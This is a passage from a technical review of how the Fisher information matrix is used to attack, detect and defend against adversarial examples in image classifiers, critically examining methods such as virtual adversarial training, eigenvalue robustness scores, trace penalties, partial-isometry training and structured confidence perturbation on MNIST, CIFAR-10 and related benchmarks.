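1. Draw a random vector of length 1.
2. Run power iteration until the vector settles on the top eigenvector of $G_x$.
3. Scale the vector to the allowed length and add it to the image.
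4. If the loss has not risen, subtract the vector instead.

The last step is necessary because an eigenvector defines a line but not which way to move along it. The quadratic form has the same value for $\eta$ and $-\eta$, although one may move the image towards the decision boundary and the other away from it.

PGD can do a rough version of the same calculation. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean image, which is why TRADES starts its attack from tiny random noise $\eta$. Close to the clean image, the gradient is approximately $G_x\eta$, so computing the attack's first gradient is approximately one round of power iteration. TRADES then takes the sign of each entry because its perturbation budget is in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

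For each image, Zhao and colleagues searched for the shortest change along either the loss gradient or the eigenvector that caused an error. The average length was 2.11 for the gradient and 1.80 for the eigenvector on MNIST, 1.11 and 1.06 on CIFAR-10, and 0.48 and 0.47 on ImageNet. The eigenvector also caused errors on slightly more images, 97.85% compared with 95.21% for the gradient on CIFAR-10.

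The advantage is small because the two directions are usually similar. With two classes, $G_x$ equals $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, so its only sensitive direction is $w$, and the loss gradient points along the same line. With more classes, the directions can differ when several wrong classes have appreciable probability, but even in the three-class example, where the prediction is fairly uncertain, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.995. In these experiments, the eigenvector is a good direction for a single step, but the loss gradient is nearly as good and takes much less computation.

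Zhao and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer on MNIST between two ordinary networks and two trained on one-step adversarial examples, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. Attacks made on the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 80.5% of the time. The adversarially trained networks also had a different activation function, so adversarial training may not be the only cause, and they leave the explanation open.

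### Detecting adversarial examples

An adversarial example made with a small change often ends up near the decision boundary, where the probabilities respond most strongly to the logits. The eigenvalues of its matrix $G_x$ should therefore be larger than those of an ordinary image. Zhao and colleagues observed this on MNIST and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise adversarial examples from the 20 largest eigenvalues of $G_x$. They included images with random noise in the ordinary class of the training data so that the detector would not simply flag any disturbance.

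The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial example higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The earlier features combine an estimate of how typical an image is with the network's uncertainty about that image.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, earlier features | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, earlier features |
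|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.1% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |
| One step towards a random wrong class | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Optimisation-based attack | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| One-step spectral attack | 93.1% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 93.5% |

The eigenvalues do better in nine of the ten comparisons. On MNIST, a detector trained on one type of attack reached at least 89% on each of the other types. But both datasets have ten classes, so at most nine of each image's 20 eigenvalues can differ from zero, and the rest contain only rounding error.

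*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) instead builds a detector from the Fisher matrix of the weights, $F_\theta$. Martin and Elster compute $F_\theta$ for a single image, whereas the Fisher–Rao norm averages over the dataset. They reason that if the weights suit an image, the image should contain little information about how to change them, so a large $F_\theta$ marks the image as unusual.

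The full matrix is too large to compute for a network with millions of weights, but it can be summarised by numbers such as the trace or the quadratic form $v^\top F_\theta v$, where $v$ is the weight gradient of the log-probability of the predicted class, optionally scaled to length 1. The quadratic form measures how much one training step on that image would change the prediction. Merging all classes except the predicted one avoids a backward pass for every class.

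Martin and Elster attacked each dataset with a ten-step gradient method and obtained AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on MNIST, 0.77 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, and 0.82 to 0.86 on a dataset of fruit photographs with 116 classes. They counted every altered image as adversarial, even if it did not fool the network. This made detection harder on MNIST, where the network still classified 52.5% of the altered images correctly. It cannot explain the lower AUCs on CIFAR-10, where the network classified only 0.2% of them correctly. We cannot conclude from these figures that $G_x$ is better for detection than $F_\theta$, because the two groups used different networks and attacks. Their detection methods also differed, since Martin and Elster applied a threshold to a single number, while Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier.

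Both detectors depend on the network's confidence, because $F_\theta$ and $G_x$ both contain the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. $F_\theta$ differs in using the Jacobian with respect to the weights. If an attacker pushes an image far enough past the decision boundary, the network becomes as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, and this matrix is small again. In the two-class linear case, $G_x$ is identical at logit differences of 5 and $-5$. Neither group reports an attack designed to evade its detector.

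### Flat functions and saturated softmaxes

The formula $\tfrac12r^2\lambda_{\max}$ suggests using the largest eigenvalue as a measure of robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components* (2019) concludes from it that this eigenvalue determines a network's adversarial behaviour around an image. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019) uses the same expansion to justify training networks to keep the eigenvalue low, which the next section covers.

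Scaling up the weights of a linear model can shrink both its loss gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix $G_x$ without moving the decision boundary. With two classes, let the difference between the logits be $s=w^\top x$, with $\|w\|_2=1$. An image with $s=2$ is then at distance 2 from the boundary. The only non-zero eigenvalue of $G_x$ is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of either class, and it equals 0.105. Multiplying all the weights by 5 raises the logit difference to 10 and $\|w\|_2^2$ to 25, but $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.000045, so the eigenvalue falls to about 0.0011.

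| Weights multiplied by | Logit difference | Probability of the predicted class | Eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.071 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0011 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | almost 1 | 0.0000002 | 2 |

A small eigenvalue can therefore mean that the logits barely respond to the image, as in the first row, or that the softmax has saturated, as in the last two. Neither makes this model more robust. The quadratic approximation is also least accurate when the softmax is saturated. With the weights multiplied by 5, it gives a KL divergence of 0.0023 at the decision boundary, where the true value is 0.69.

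The Fisher information matrix $G_x$ does not depend on how a model is written down, as long as the predicted probabilities stay the same, and Zhao and colleagues count this as a strength. But an attacker only needs to change which class has the highest probability. Multiplying all the logits by 5 preserves that class for every input but changes the probabilities, and therefore $G_x$.

Their main evidence for the eigenvalue as a measure of vulnerability is a plot of 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest harmful change falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises. The linear model produces such a line. If $k$ is the length of $w$ and $D$ the distance to the boundary, then for confident predictions

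$$\log\lambda_{\max}\approx2\log k-kD .$$

Within one network, a lower eigenvalue then goes with a larger distance, but the line depends on $k$. An eigenvalue of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of 6.9 if $k=1$ and 2.0 if $k=5$. The plot therefore supports using the eigenvalue to compare images within a network, but not to compare networks whose logits differ in scale.

Training increases this scale because, once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further by enlarging the logits. Grementieri and Fioresi found that $G_x$ is informative only well before the end of training, because it loses rank at images where the prediction has converged. Saturation does not affect $J$, so examining $J$ separately helps to tell the two cases apart. In the table, the length of $w$ rises from 0.1 to 10 while the eigenvalue first rises and then falls. But $J$ alone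 does not measure robustness either, and has to be compared with the gap between the logits.

### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness score

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless proposed the largest eigenvalue as a general robustness metric in their June 2026 preprint. They average either the eigenvalue over a set of images, where lower is better, or its inverse, where higher is better. Both versions are attractive because they do not depend on a particular attack. The researchers present the metric as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, but also rank networks with it.

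They first rank four architectures theoretically. The largest eigenvalue of $G_x$ is at most $\|\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\|_\sigma$ times the squared spectral norm of $J$, and they bound the norm of $J$ using the spectral norms of the layers. Their main theorem replaces the first factor with the largest $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is too small by a factor of 2 when the probability is split evenly between two classes, but their appendix has the correct factor. From these bounds they rank DenseNet121 as the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer.

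This ranking does not follow from the formulas without further assumptions about the weights. For VGG16 the bound is a product of layer norms. For ResNet18 each block contributes a factor of one plus a product of norms, because the block's input also bypasses its layers. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1, the formula gives 1 for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet18, with the 12 blocks they count. On that assumption VGG16 would be more robust. The bounds can also be far above the true sensitivity, as the products of spectral norms in the previous section were.

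The experiments contradict the ranking for VGG16. Zhang and colleagues trained the four networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. They then computed six measures on 500 images. The two attacks ran for 20 steps, and PGD had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Of the other measures, the local gradient is taken at the image, and CLEVER estimates the largest gradient in a region around it.

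| Network | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner success | Local gradient | CLEVER | Average eigenvalue | Average inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 94.8% | 54.6% | 0.47 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 5.2 |
| ResNet18 | 89.2% | 23.0% | 0.29 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 124.6 |
| ViT-B-16 | 97.0% | 39.4% | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 77.4 |
| VGG16 | 56.0% | 14.3% | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

All six measures rank VGG16 as the most robust network, while the bounds rank it second from the bottom. Zhang and colleagues call the theory largely consistent with the experiments because DenseNet121 comes last on most measures and the transformer does well on some. Under PGD, however, the transformer is the least robust of the four networks. The researchers disregard the PGD results because the networks were trained against a different attack, but an attack-independent metric should be informative in such cases.

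The average inverse eigenvalue for VGG16 is hard to explain without saturation. The inverse of its average eigenvalue is only about 11, so most of the score must come from a minority of images with extremely small eigenvalues. In the linear model with weights multiplied by 10, the inverse eigenvalue is about 4.9 million. Ten images with that value out of 500 would produce almost the whole VGG16 score, and they would all be as close to the boundary as before the rescaling.

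VGG16 may still be the most robust of these networks, since both attacks succeeded least often against it. But saturation also weakens attacks that follow the loss gradient, and 20 steps of PGD are not enough to rule out that explanation.

Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they describe regions of high confidence as stable and robust. In an appendix, they attribute the tiny eigenvalues of a ResNet18 on MNIST to its very certain predictions and set the dataset aside as an outlier. The ResNet18's average inverse eigenvalue on MNIST is 24,511, a quarter of the VGG16 score that they keep.

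In another appendix table, VGG16 has an average inverse of 1.04 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four networks and about 94,000 times smaller than the score above. The accompanying text calls this table consistent with the theory, although DenseNet121 ranks last by the bounds. The two tables probably describe networks that were trained differently, but a score that varies this much is still hard to interpret.

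The average eigenvalue can also fall sharply while a network remains vulnerable to some attacks. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the average eigenvalue by 66% and that attack's success rate by 68%, but it lowered PGD's success rate by only 13%, to 86.7%.

Which dataset appears safer depends on whether the score is the eigenvalue or its inverse. For ResNet18, the average eigenvalue is 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, so ImageNet appears safer. The average inverse is 36.3 on the X-rays and 1.4 on ImageNet, so the X-rays appear safer. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet photographs.

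Zhang and colleagues also offer a version for models whose gradients are unavailable, which measures how the log-probabilities change along random directions and keeps the largest result. For ResNet18, this gave 0.0056 on the X-rays and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, where the method with gradients gave 5.95 and 0.73. These estimates are about 1,000 and 200 times too low, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the few directions that matter. In their simulation with 10,000 input values and ten classes, sampling in the input space underestimated the eigenvalue by 99.8%, while sampling with the small matrix $P$ underestimated it by 13.9%. But building $P$ requires gradients. They argue that the version without gradients is still useful because it ranks the datasets in the same order, but they tested this on only two datasets.

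A comparison with the networks on RobustBench would be more informative, since AutoAttack results already exist for them. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work.

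## Training against the Fisher information matrix

The largest eigenvalue of $G_x$ can be small because a network is robust around an image, or only because its softmax has saturated. This ambiguity matters even more for a training penalty than for a robustness score, because training tends to lower the penalty in whichever way is easiest. The methods below all start from this eigenvalue or its eigenvector, but each replaces it with something easier to compute or stricter, and the replacement largely determines what the network learns.

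### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) began as a way to improve accuracy on clean data. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, added this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\alpha\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the model's current prediction, which the optimiser treats as a constant. Because this prediction takes the place of the label (hence "virtual"), unlabelled images can contribute to the penalty.

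TRADES later used nearly the same penalty with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The main differences are that TRADES searches for the worst change in ten steps and also adjusts the clean prediction. VAT uses a much shorter search, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, describe as follows:

1. Draw a random vector $d$ of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence at $x+\xi d$, with $\xi=10^{-6}$.
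3. Scale this gradient to length $\epsilon$. The result is $r$.
4. Compute the KL divergence at $x+r$ and its gradient with respect to the weights, with $r$ and the clean prediction held fixed.

Step 2 is approximately one round of power iteration on $G_x$, like the first step of the TRADES attack, so $r$ points roughly along the top eigenvector. Each batch takes about three forward and backward passes, including the one for the ordinary loss, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD training.

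Holding $r$ fixed in step 4 is consistent with Danskin's theorem. In their 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues also tried differentiating through $r$, but found the derivative so volatile that the penalty no longer worked.

Running more than one round of power iteration did not help. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that in their networks the largest eigenvalue was far above the second largest. The low rank of $G_x$ probably helps as well. Multiplying by $G_x$ removes every component of the random vector along directions that do not affect the prediction, and CIFAR-10 has at least 3,063 such directions.

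Suppose that one eigenvalue is 1, eight are 0.5 and the rest are zero, and that the random vector has equal components along the nine sensitive directions. After one round, $d^\top G_xd$ is 0.67, two thirds of the maximum, compared with an average of 0.0016 for a random direction.

### The eigenvalue and the full budget

For a small budget, the VAT penalty is about $\tfrac12\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. It depends on $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ only through the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$, so only one of them needs tuning. If $r$ were a random vector of the same length, the average penalty would be $\tfrac12\alpha\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G_x)/n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this average is at least 341 times smaller than the VAT penalty, because $n = 3072$ and the trace is at most nine times the largest eigenvalue.

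*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) makes the same comparison between Gaussian noise and adversarial training, and concludes that noise becomes less efficient as the input dimension grows. It also argues that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Fisher information of a network's internal representation with respect to its input, although this can hold only for small changes to the input.

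Random directions work less well than adversarial ones, even with a larger penalty weight. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues tuned the random version's weight separately and averaged nine random directions at every update to reduce the noise, but its test error was still higher than VAT's.

For logistic regression with a small budget $\epsilon$, the 2015 paper gives the penalty as $\tfrac12\epsilon^2p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. This vanishes as the prediction approaches certainty, which is the saturation problem again. VAT largely avoids the problem because it uses the quadratic approximation only to choose a direction, then measures the divergence at the full distance $\epsilon$.

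The saturated two-class model from the previous section shows the difference. Its logit difference is 10, the boundary is 2 away and the largest eigenvalue is 0.0011. With a budget of 2.5, the divergence predicted from the eigenvalue is 0.0035. In fact, a perturbation of that size can lower the logit difference to $-2.5$, which gives a divergence of 2.6, more than 700 times the prediction. TRADES and FIRE, the Fisher–Rao method of Picot and colleagues, also measure the change at a finite distance. For all three methods, a small penalty is good evidence of robustness only if the search found nearly the worst change.

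### What VAT improved

VAT lowered the error on clean test images in every comparison with random directions:

| Task | No penalty | Random directions | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

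On MNIST with all labels, VAT also had a lower error than training on one-step adversarial examples, which gave 0.71% with an $\ell_2$ budget and 0.79% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The gains were largest where labels were scarce, because the penalty then uses the unlabelled images.

We can infer little about robustness from these results. Miyato and colleagues tested it by training CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT and attacking both with the perturbations that VAT uses in training. The VAT network made far fewer errors at perturbation sizes that left the images recognisable to people. But it had been trained against this same single-step attack, and FGSM training shows that such a test can be very misleading. They reported no results under PGD. The best evidence that a penalty of this kind improves robustness comes from TRADES, which uses a much more thorough search for adversarial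 perturbations.

### From the largest eigenvalue to the sum of 1/p

Shen, Peng and colleagues did set out to defend against attacks, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019). They start from the loss

$$L+\mu\,\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$$

and give two reasons not to use it directly. $G_x$ is huge for a large image, and its largest eigenvalue has no explicit formula. They therefore change the penalty in three steps.

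The first step replaces $G_x$ with a smaller matrix. Let $s=(p_1,\dots,p_C)$ be the vector of class probabilities and $J_s$ its Jacobian with respect to the image. Then

$$G_x=J_s^\top G_sJ_s,$$

where $G_s$ is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the probabilities themselves and has only $C$ rows. Shen and colleagues penalise $\lambda_{\max}(G_s)$ instead of $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$. Next they replace the largest eigenvalue with the trace, which is never smaller. Finally they compute the trace. The derivative of $\log p_i$ is $1/p_i$ with respect to $p_i$ and zero with respect to the other probabilities, so

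$$\mathrm{tr}\,G_s=\sum_ip_i\cdot\frac1{p_i^2}=\sum_i\frac1{p_i}.$$

The training loss becomes $L+\mu\sum_i1/p_i$. It needs no input gradient and adds almost no computation.

Replacing the largest eigenvalue with the trace is sound, because a small trace implies a small largest eigenvalue. But dropping $J_s$ is a mistake, because nothing else in the new loss limits it. The largest eigenvalue of $G_x$ is at most $\|J_s\|_\sigma^2\,\lambda_{\max}(G_s)$, so a small $G_s$ limits that eigenvalue only if $J_s$ is also limited.

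The two factors also tend to change in opposite directions. As a class's probability approaches zero, $1/p_i$ grows without limit, but the gradient of $p_i$ shrinks in proportion to $p_i$. In the two-class model with a logit difference of 2, the penalty (the sum of $1/p_i$) is 9.5, and the largest eigenvalue of $G_x$, which the penalty is supposed to control, is 0.105. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises the penalty to about 22,000 and lowers the eigenvalue to 0.0011.

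The original obstacles did not require this step, because VAT had already shown how to approximate the top eigenvector with one extra gradient, and one backward pass is enough to estimate $\mathrm{tr}\,G_x$. Shen and colleagues did not test either estimate as a penalty.

### A penalty on confidence

The softmax contributes the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ to $G_x$, in terms of the logits. The table compares this matrix with the penalty for ten classes, where the correct class has probability $p$ and the other nine split the rest equally.

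| $p$ | Sum of $1/p_i$ | Trace of the softmax matrix | Its largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 164 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 811 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8,101 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The penalty is smallest for a uniform prediction, where the trace of the softmax matrix is largest. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix peaks at a moderate confidence. As the model becomes certain, the trace and the largest eigenvalue both fall towards zero, while the penalty grows without limit.

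Shen and colleagues conclude that overconfident predictions are vulnerable, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who use the largest eigenvalue of $G_x$ as a robustness score, conclude that confident predictions are stable. Both groups start from the same matrix, but Shen's group looks at its factor in terms of probabilities and Zhang's group at its factor in terms of logits. Neither factor determines robustness without its corresponding Jacobian.

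At the strengths used in the experiments, the regulariser makes the model much less confident. With cross-entropy, ten classes and $\mu=0.02$, the loss for an image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.31 and each of the others about 0.08. Shen and colleagues argue that this need not reduce accuracy, because only the order of the probabilities matters. They are right, and clean accuracy on MNIST stayed near 99%. But lower confidence need not improve robustness either, because dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 makes every prediction less confident without moving any decision boundary.

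Label smoothing has a similar effect. It takes a share $\alpha$ of the correct class's target probability and spreads it evenly over all classes, so the loss is lowest when the prediction matches this smoothed target. An optimal probability of 0.31 for the correct class corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.77$, far more than the 0.1 that Wu, Song and colleagues used in their vision transformers. As a class's predicted probability $p_i$ approaches zero, the penalty grows like $1/p_i$ in Shen and colleagues' loss and like $-\log p_i$ with label smoothing. Shen and colleagues consider their method easier to explain because they derived it from Fisher information. Without the Jacobian, it loses that advantage, and label smoothing better describes what they tested.

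### The trace penalty on MNIST

Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with $\mu=0.024$ and measured how large a change nine attacks needed to cause an error. The mean $\ell_\infty$ distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.073 to 0.110 under PGD and from 0.107 to 0.170 under FGSM. All nine attacks needed larger changes than before, so the penalty had some effect beyond the spectral attack. But the PGD average of 0.110 is little more than a third of the customary MNIST budget of 0.3.

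The gains in $\ell_2$ are smaller than they look. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the reported mean distance rises by 41%, from 0.00145 to 0.00204. These numbers cannot be Euclidean lengths on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, because a single step of 1/255 in one pixel already has a length of 0.0039. If they are mean squared changes per pixel, the corresponding lengths are about 1.07 and 1.26, an increase of 19%.

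For attacks of a fixed size, the results depend heavily on the attack. The fooling ratio is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. All the attacks compared here had an $\ell_2$ size of 6, which is enough to change every pixel by 0.21. With $\mu=0.022$, the one-step spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues had a fooling ratio below 10%. With $\mu=0.02$, other one-step attacks had ratios above 60%. The defended network is therefore vulnerable to changes of this size, but the spectral attack fails to find most of them.

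This is surprising, because the top eigenvector and the loss gradient usually point in nearly the same direction. Lower confidence may explain the difference. For the predictions in the table above, the largest eigenvalue of the softmax matrix is $10p$ times each of the other non-zero ones, which is 9.9 times when $p=0.99$ but only 3.1 times when $p=0.31$. At lower confidence, the top eigenvector of $G_x$ is therefore more likely to describe a shift of probability among the wrong classes, which need not cause an error.

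For CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, they reported fooling ratios only for the spectral attack. Those ratios also fell, but the MNIST results show why a drop against that attack alone does not establish robustness.

In the transfer tests, the defended network correctly classified 97.47% of the FGSM examples made for the original network, while the original network correctly classified only 54.33% of those made for the defended one. This is limited evidence for the defence, because the attacks looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, and another network often still correctly classifies an image that barely crosses the first network's decision boundary. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, even the undefended network correctly classified 97.47% of the examples made for the defended one.

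An independent test was much less favourable. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, trained a similar MNIST network with this penalty and ran AutoAttack on it. The network's accuracy was 1.68% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.03% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 35.70% and 10.38% for the same network without any defence. The result may depend on the penalty weight they chose, but it suggests that the penalty can make a network less robust.

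### The partial-isometry penalty

Shi-Garrier and colleagues restore the Jacobian and also address a question that the eigenvalue alone leaves open, namely how much sensitivity a prediction can tolerate. Let $\delta$ now be the Fisher–Rao distance from the prediction at $x$ to the nearest prediction with a different top class. A change $v$ of the image moves the prediction by about $\sqrt{v^\top G_xv}$. To first order, no change of length up to $\epsilon$ can therefore cause an error if

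$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\le\frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This condition accounts for the distance to the class boundary, but a model can still satisfy it through saturation. In the two-class model with a logit difference of 10, $\delta$ is about 1.56 and the eigenvalue is 0.0011, so the condition holds for any $\epsilon$ up to 46, even though the true distance to the boundary is 2.

Their penalty is stricter, because it asks every non-zero eigenvalue to equal $\delta^2/\epsilon^2$. The network then preserves distances, up to a constant factor, along all the directions that affect the prediction, which is what "partial isometry" means. In terms of the $m=C-1$ eigenvalues that can differ from zero, the penalty is

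$$\frac1{m^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m\left(\lambda_i-\frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)^2}.$$

Shi-Garrier and colleagues chose the equality because it worked better in their experiments. It probably did so because it rules out saturation. For $\epsilon=2$, the equality requires an eigenvalue of about 0.6, but the saturated model's is only 0.0011. However, the penalty also raises low sensitivities that would do no harm, which may contribute to the loss of clean accuracy described below.

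Another approximation weakens the condition by replacing $\delta$ with the distance from the prediction to the uniform distribution, which is easy to compute but never smaller than $\delta$. For a fully confident prediction among ten classes, $\delta$ is 1.57 and the replacement is 2.50. In that case, a network that meets the condition for a budget $\epsilon$ is safe, to first order, only up to $0.63\epsilon$. The error is largest when two classes are tied at 0.5, where robustness matters most. The true distance is then zero, but the replacement is still 2.21.

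The MNIST experiments used $\epsilon=5.6$, the Euclidean length of a change of 0.2 in every pixel. The table below gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over ten runs. The published table lists an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.5. These are almost certainly swapped, because 1.5 exceeds the whole pixel range, and the headings below correct this.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$, 1.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.15 |
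|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Sum of $1/p_i$ | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| PGD training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

The partial-isometry penalty does better than the other penalties, but it gains 8 and 12 points over ordinary training, while PGD training gains 38 and 85. PGD training leads even under the $\ell_2$ attack, although it used an $\ell_\infty$ budget. It also keeps its clean accuracy, whereas the partial-isometry penalty more than triples the clean error, from 0.99% to 3.49%.

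Shi-Garrier and colleagues nevertheless claim better robustness than adversarial training against large perturbations, based on a separate test with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy on correctly classified images fell to 50% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 for the ordinary network, 0.325 for the adversarially trained one and 0.4 for the one with their penalty. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack results, where accuracy is only 22.15% at 0.15. Each PGD step was 0.01, so all 40 must go in the same direction to move a pixel by 0.4. The attack was probably too weak, and gradient masking may have weakened it further.

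On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet121 and tested it only with PGD examples transferred from an undefended network of the same design. At 8/255, accuracy was 0.47% without a defence, 4.05% with the sum of $1/p_i$, 39.68% with partial isometry and 66.61% with FGSM training. The partial-isometry network had the lowest clean accuracy of the four, at 76.86%, compared with 80.78% for FGSM training. Transferred examples are a weak test, and they barely affected the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The partial-isometry network's 37-point drop from its clean accuracy therefore suggests that it would do much worse under a direct attack.

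The penalty requires the full Jacobian of the class probabilities. On MNIST this made training almost six times slower than ordinary training, though still faster than training with ten PGD steps.

### Training on the top eigenvector

Structured confidence perturbation (SCP), a 2026 method of Wei and colleagues, goes back to training on altered images. For each image it finds the top eigenvector $v$ of $G_x$ from the small $C$-by-$C$ matrix, and forms

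$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v),\qquad\epsilon=8/255.$$

The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy on equal numbers of clean and altered images. The companion method, single point perturbation (SPP), uses an attack that takes several steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

Wei and colleagues justify SCP by showing that the top eigenvector maximises the KL divergence to second order. This is true for an $\ell_2$ budget. Taking the sign of each entry produces a change that fits an $\ell_\infty$ budget but may not maximise the divergence within it.

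Zhao and colleagues reverse the eigenvector if the loss has not risen, but the published SCP algorithm also omits this step. In a linear two-class model, SCP therefore takes either the FGSM step or an opposite step that makes the image easier to classify. If the code follows the published algorithm, some of the "adversarial" images may be harmless. Where the sign is right, SCP is close to FGSM training without a random start, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

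These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM stand for training on two other iterative attacks. The first uses momentum, and the second works on patches of the image.

| Training | Clean | Carlini–Wagner, 10 steps | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Median eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 46.20% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 48.74% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| MI-FGSM | 81.92% | 50.98% | 64.11% | 0.226 |
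| PI-FGSM | 82.61% | 48.37% | 64.22% | 0.133 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 60.33% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 55.25% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

SCP's accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.5 percentage points higher than that of TRADES and 8.1 points higher than that of PGD training. The advantage is similar or larger on deeper networks, and SCP reaches 72.50% on a ResNet-50, compared with 64.69% for TRADES.

But the test does not match the training, because the $\ell_\infty$ training steps of 8/255 can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, while AutoAttack had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The results therefore cannot show whether the networks withstand the perturbations they trained on, or whether SCP suffers from catastrophic overfitting at that size. The paper gives no AutoAttack result for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and its appendix contains only proofs.

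The mismatch may favour the new methods. SCP changes nearly every value by the full 8/255, whereas PGD usually leaves some values inside the limit, so SCP trains on changes with a larger $\ell_2$ norm. The published SPP algorithm has no step that clips the total change to the budget. The code may include one, but if it doesn't, SPP trains on larger changes than the methods it is compared with.

The baselines look weak as well. Clean accuracy for PGD training falls from 78.87% on a ResNet-18 to 75.38% on a ResNet-50, although larger networks normally do better. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Gonçalves and colleagues reaches 85.04%. SPP and SCP train on equal numbers of clean and altered images, which probably explains part of their higher clean accuracy. That higher accuracy raises the limit on their robust accuracy. AutoAttack caused errors on 14.8% of the images that the SCP network classified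 correctly, compared with 19.6% for TRADES and 20.9% for PGD training.

The gain may not come from the choice of eigenvector. SPP never computes an eigenvector, yet it is within half a point of SCP under AutoAttack and 5 points better under the Carlini–Wagner attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SPP is also slightly better under AutoAttack (24.30% against 23.20% on a ResNet-18). Wei and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector is harder to estimate with so many classes and that a single step is unreliable when the network underfits. All their methods also did worse on a vision transformer, where the size of the input gradient varied more from batch to batch (a relative variation of 0.345, against 0.247 for the ResNet-18).

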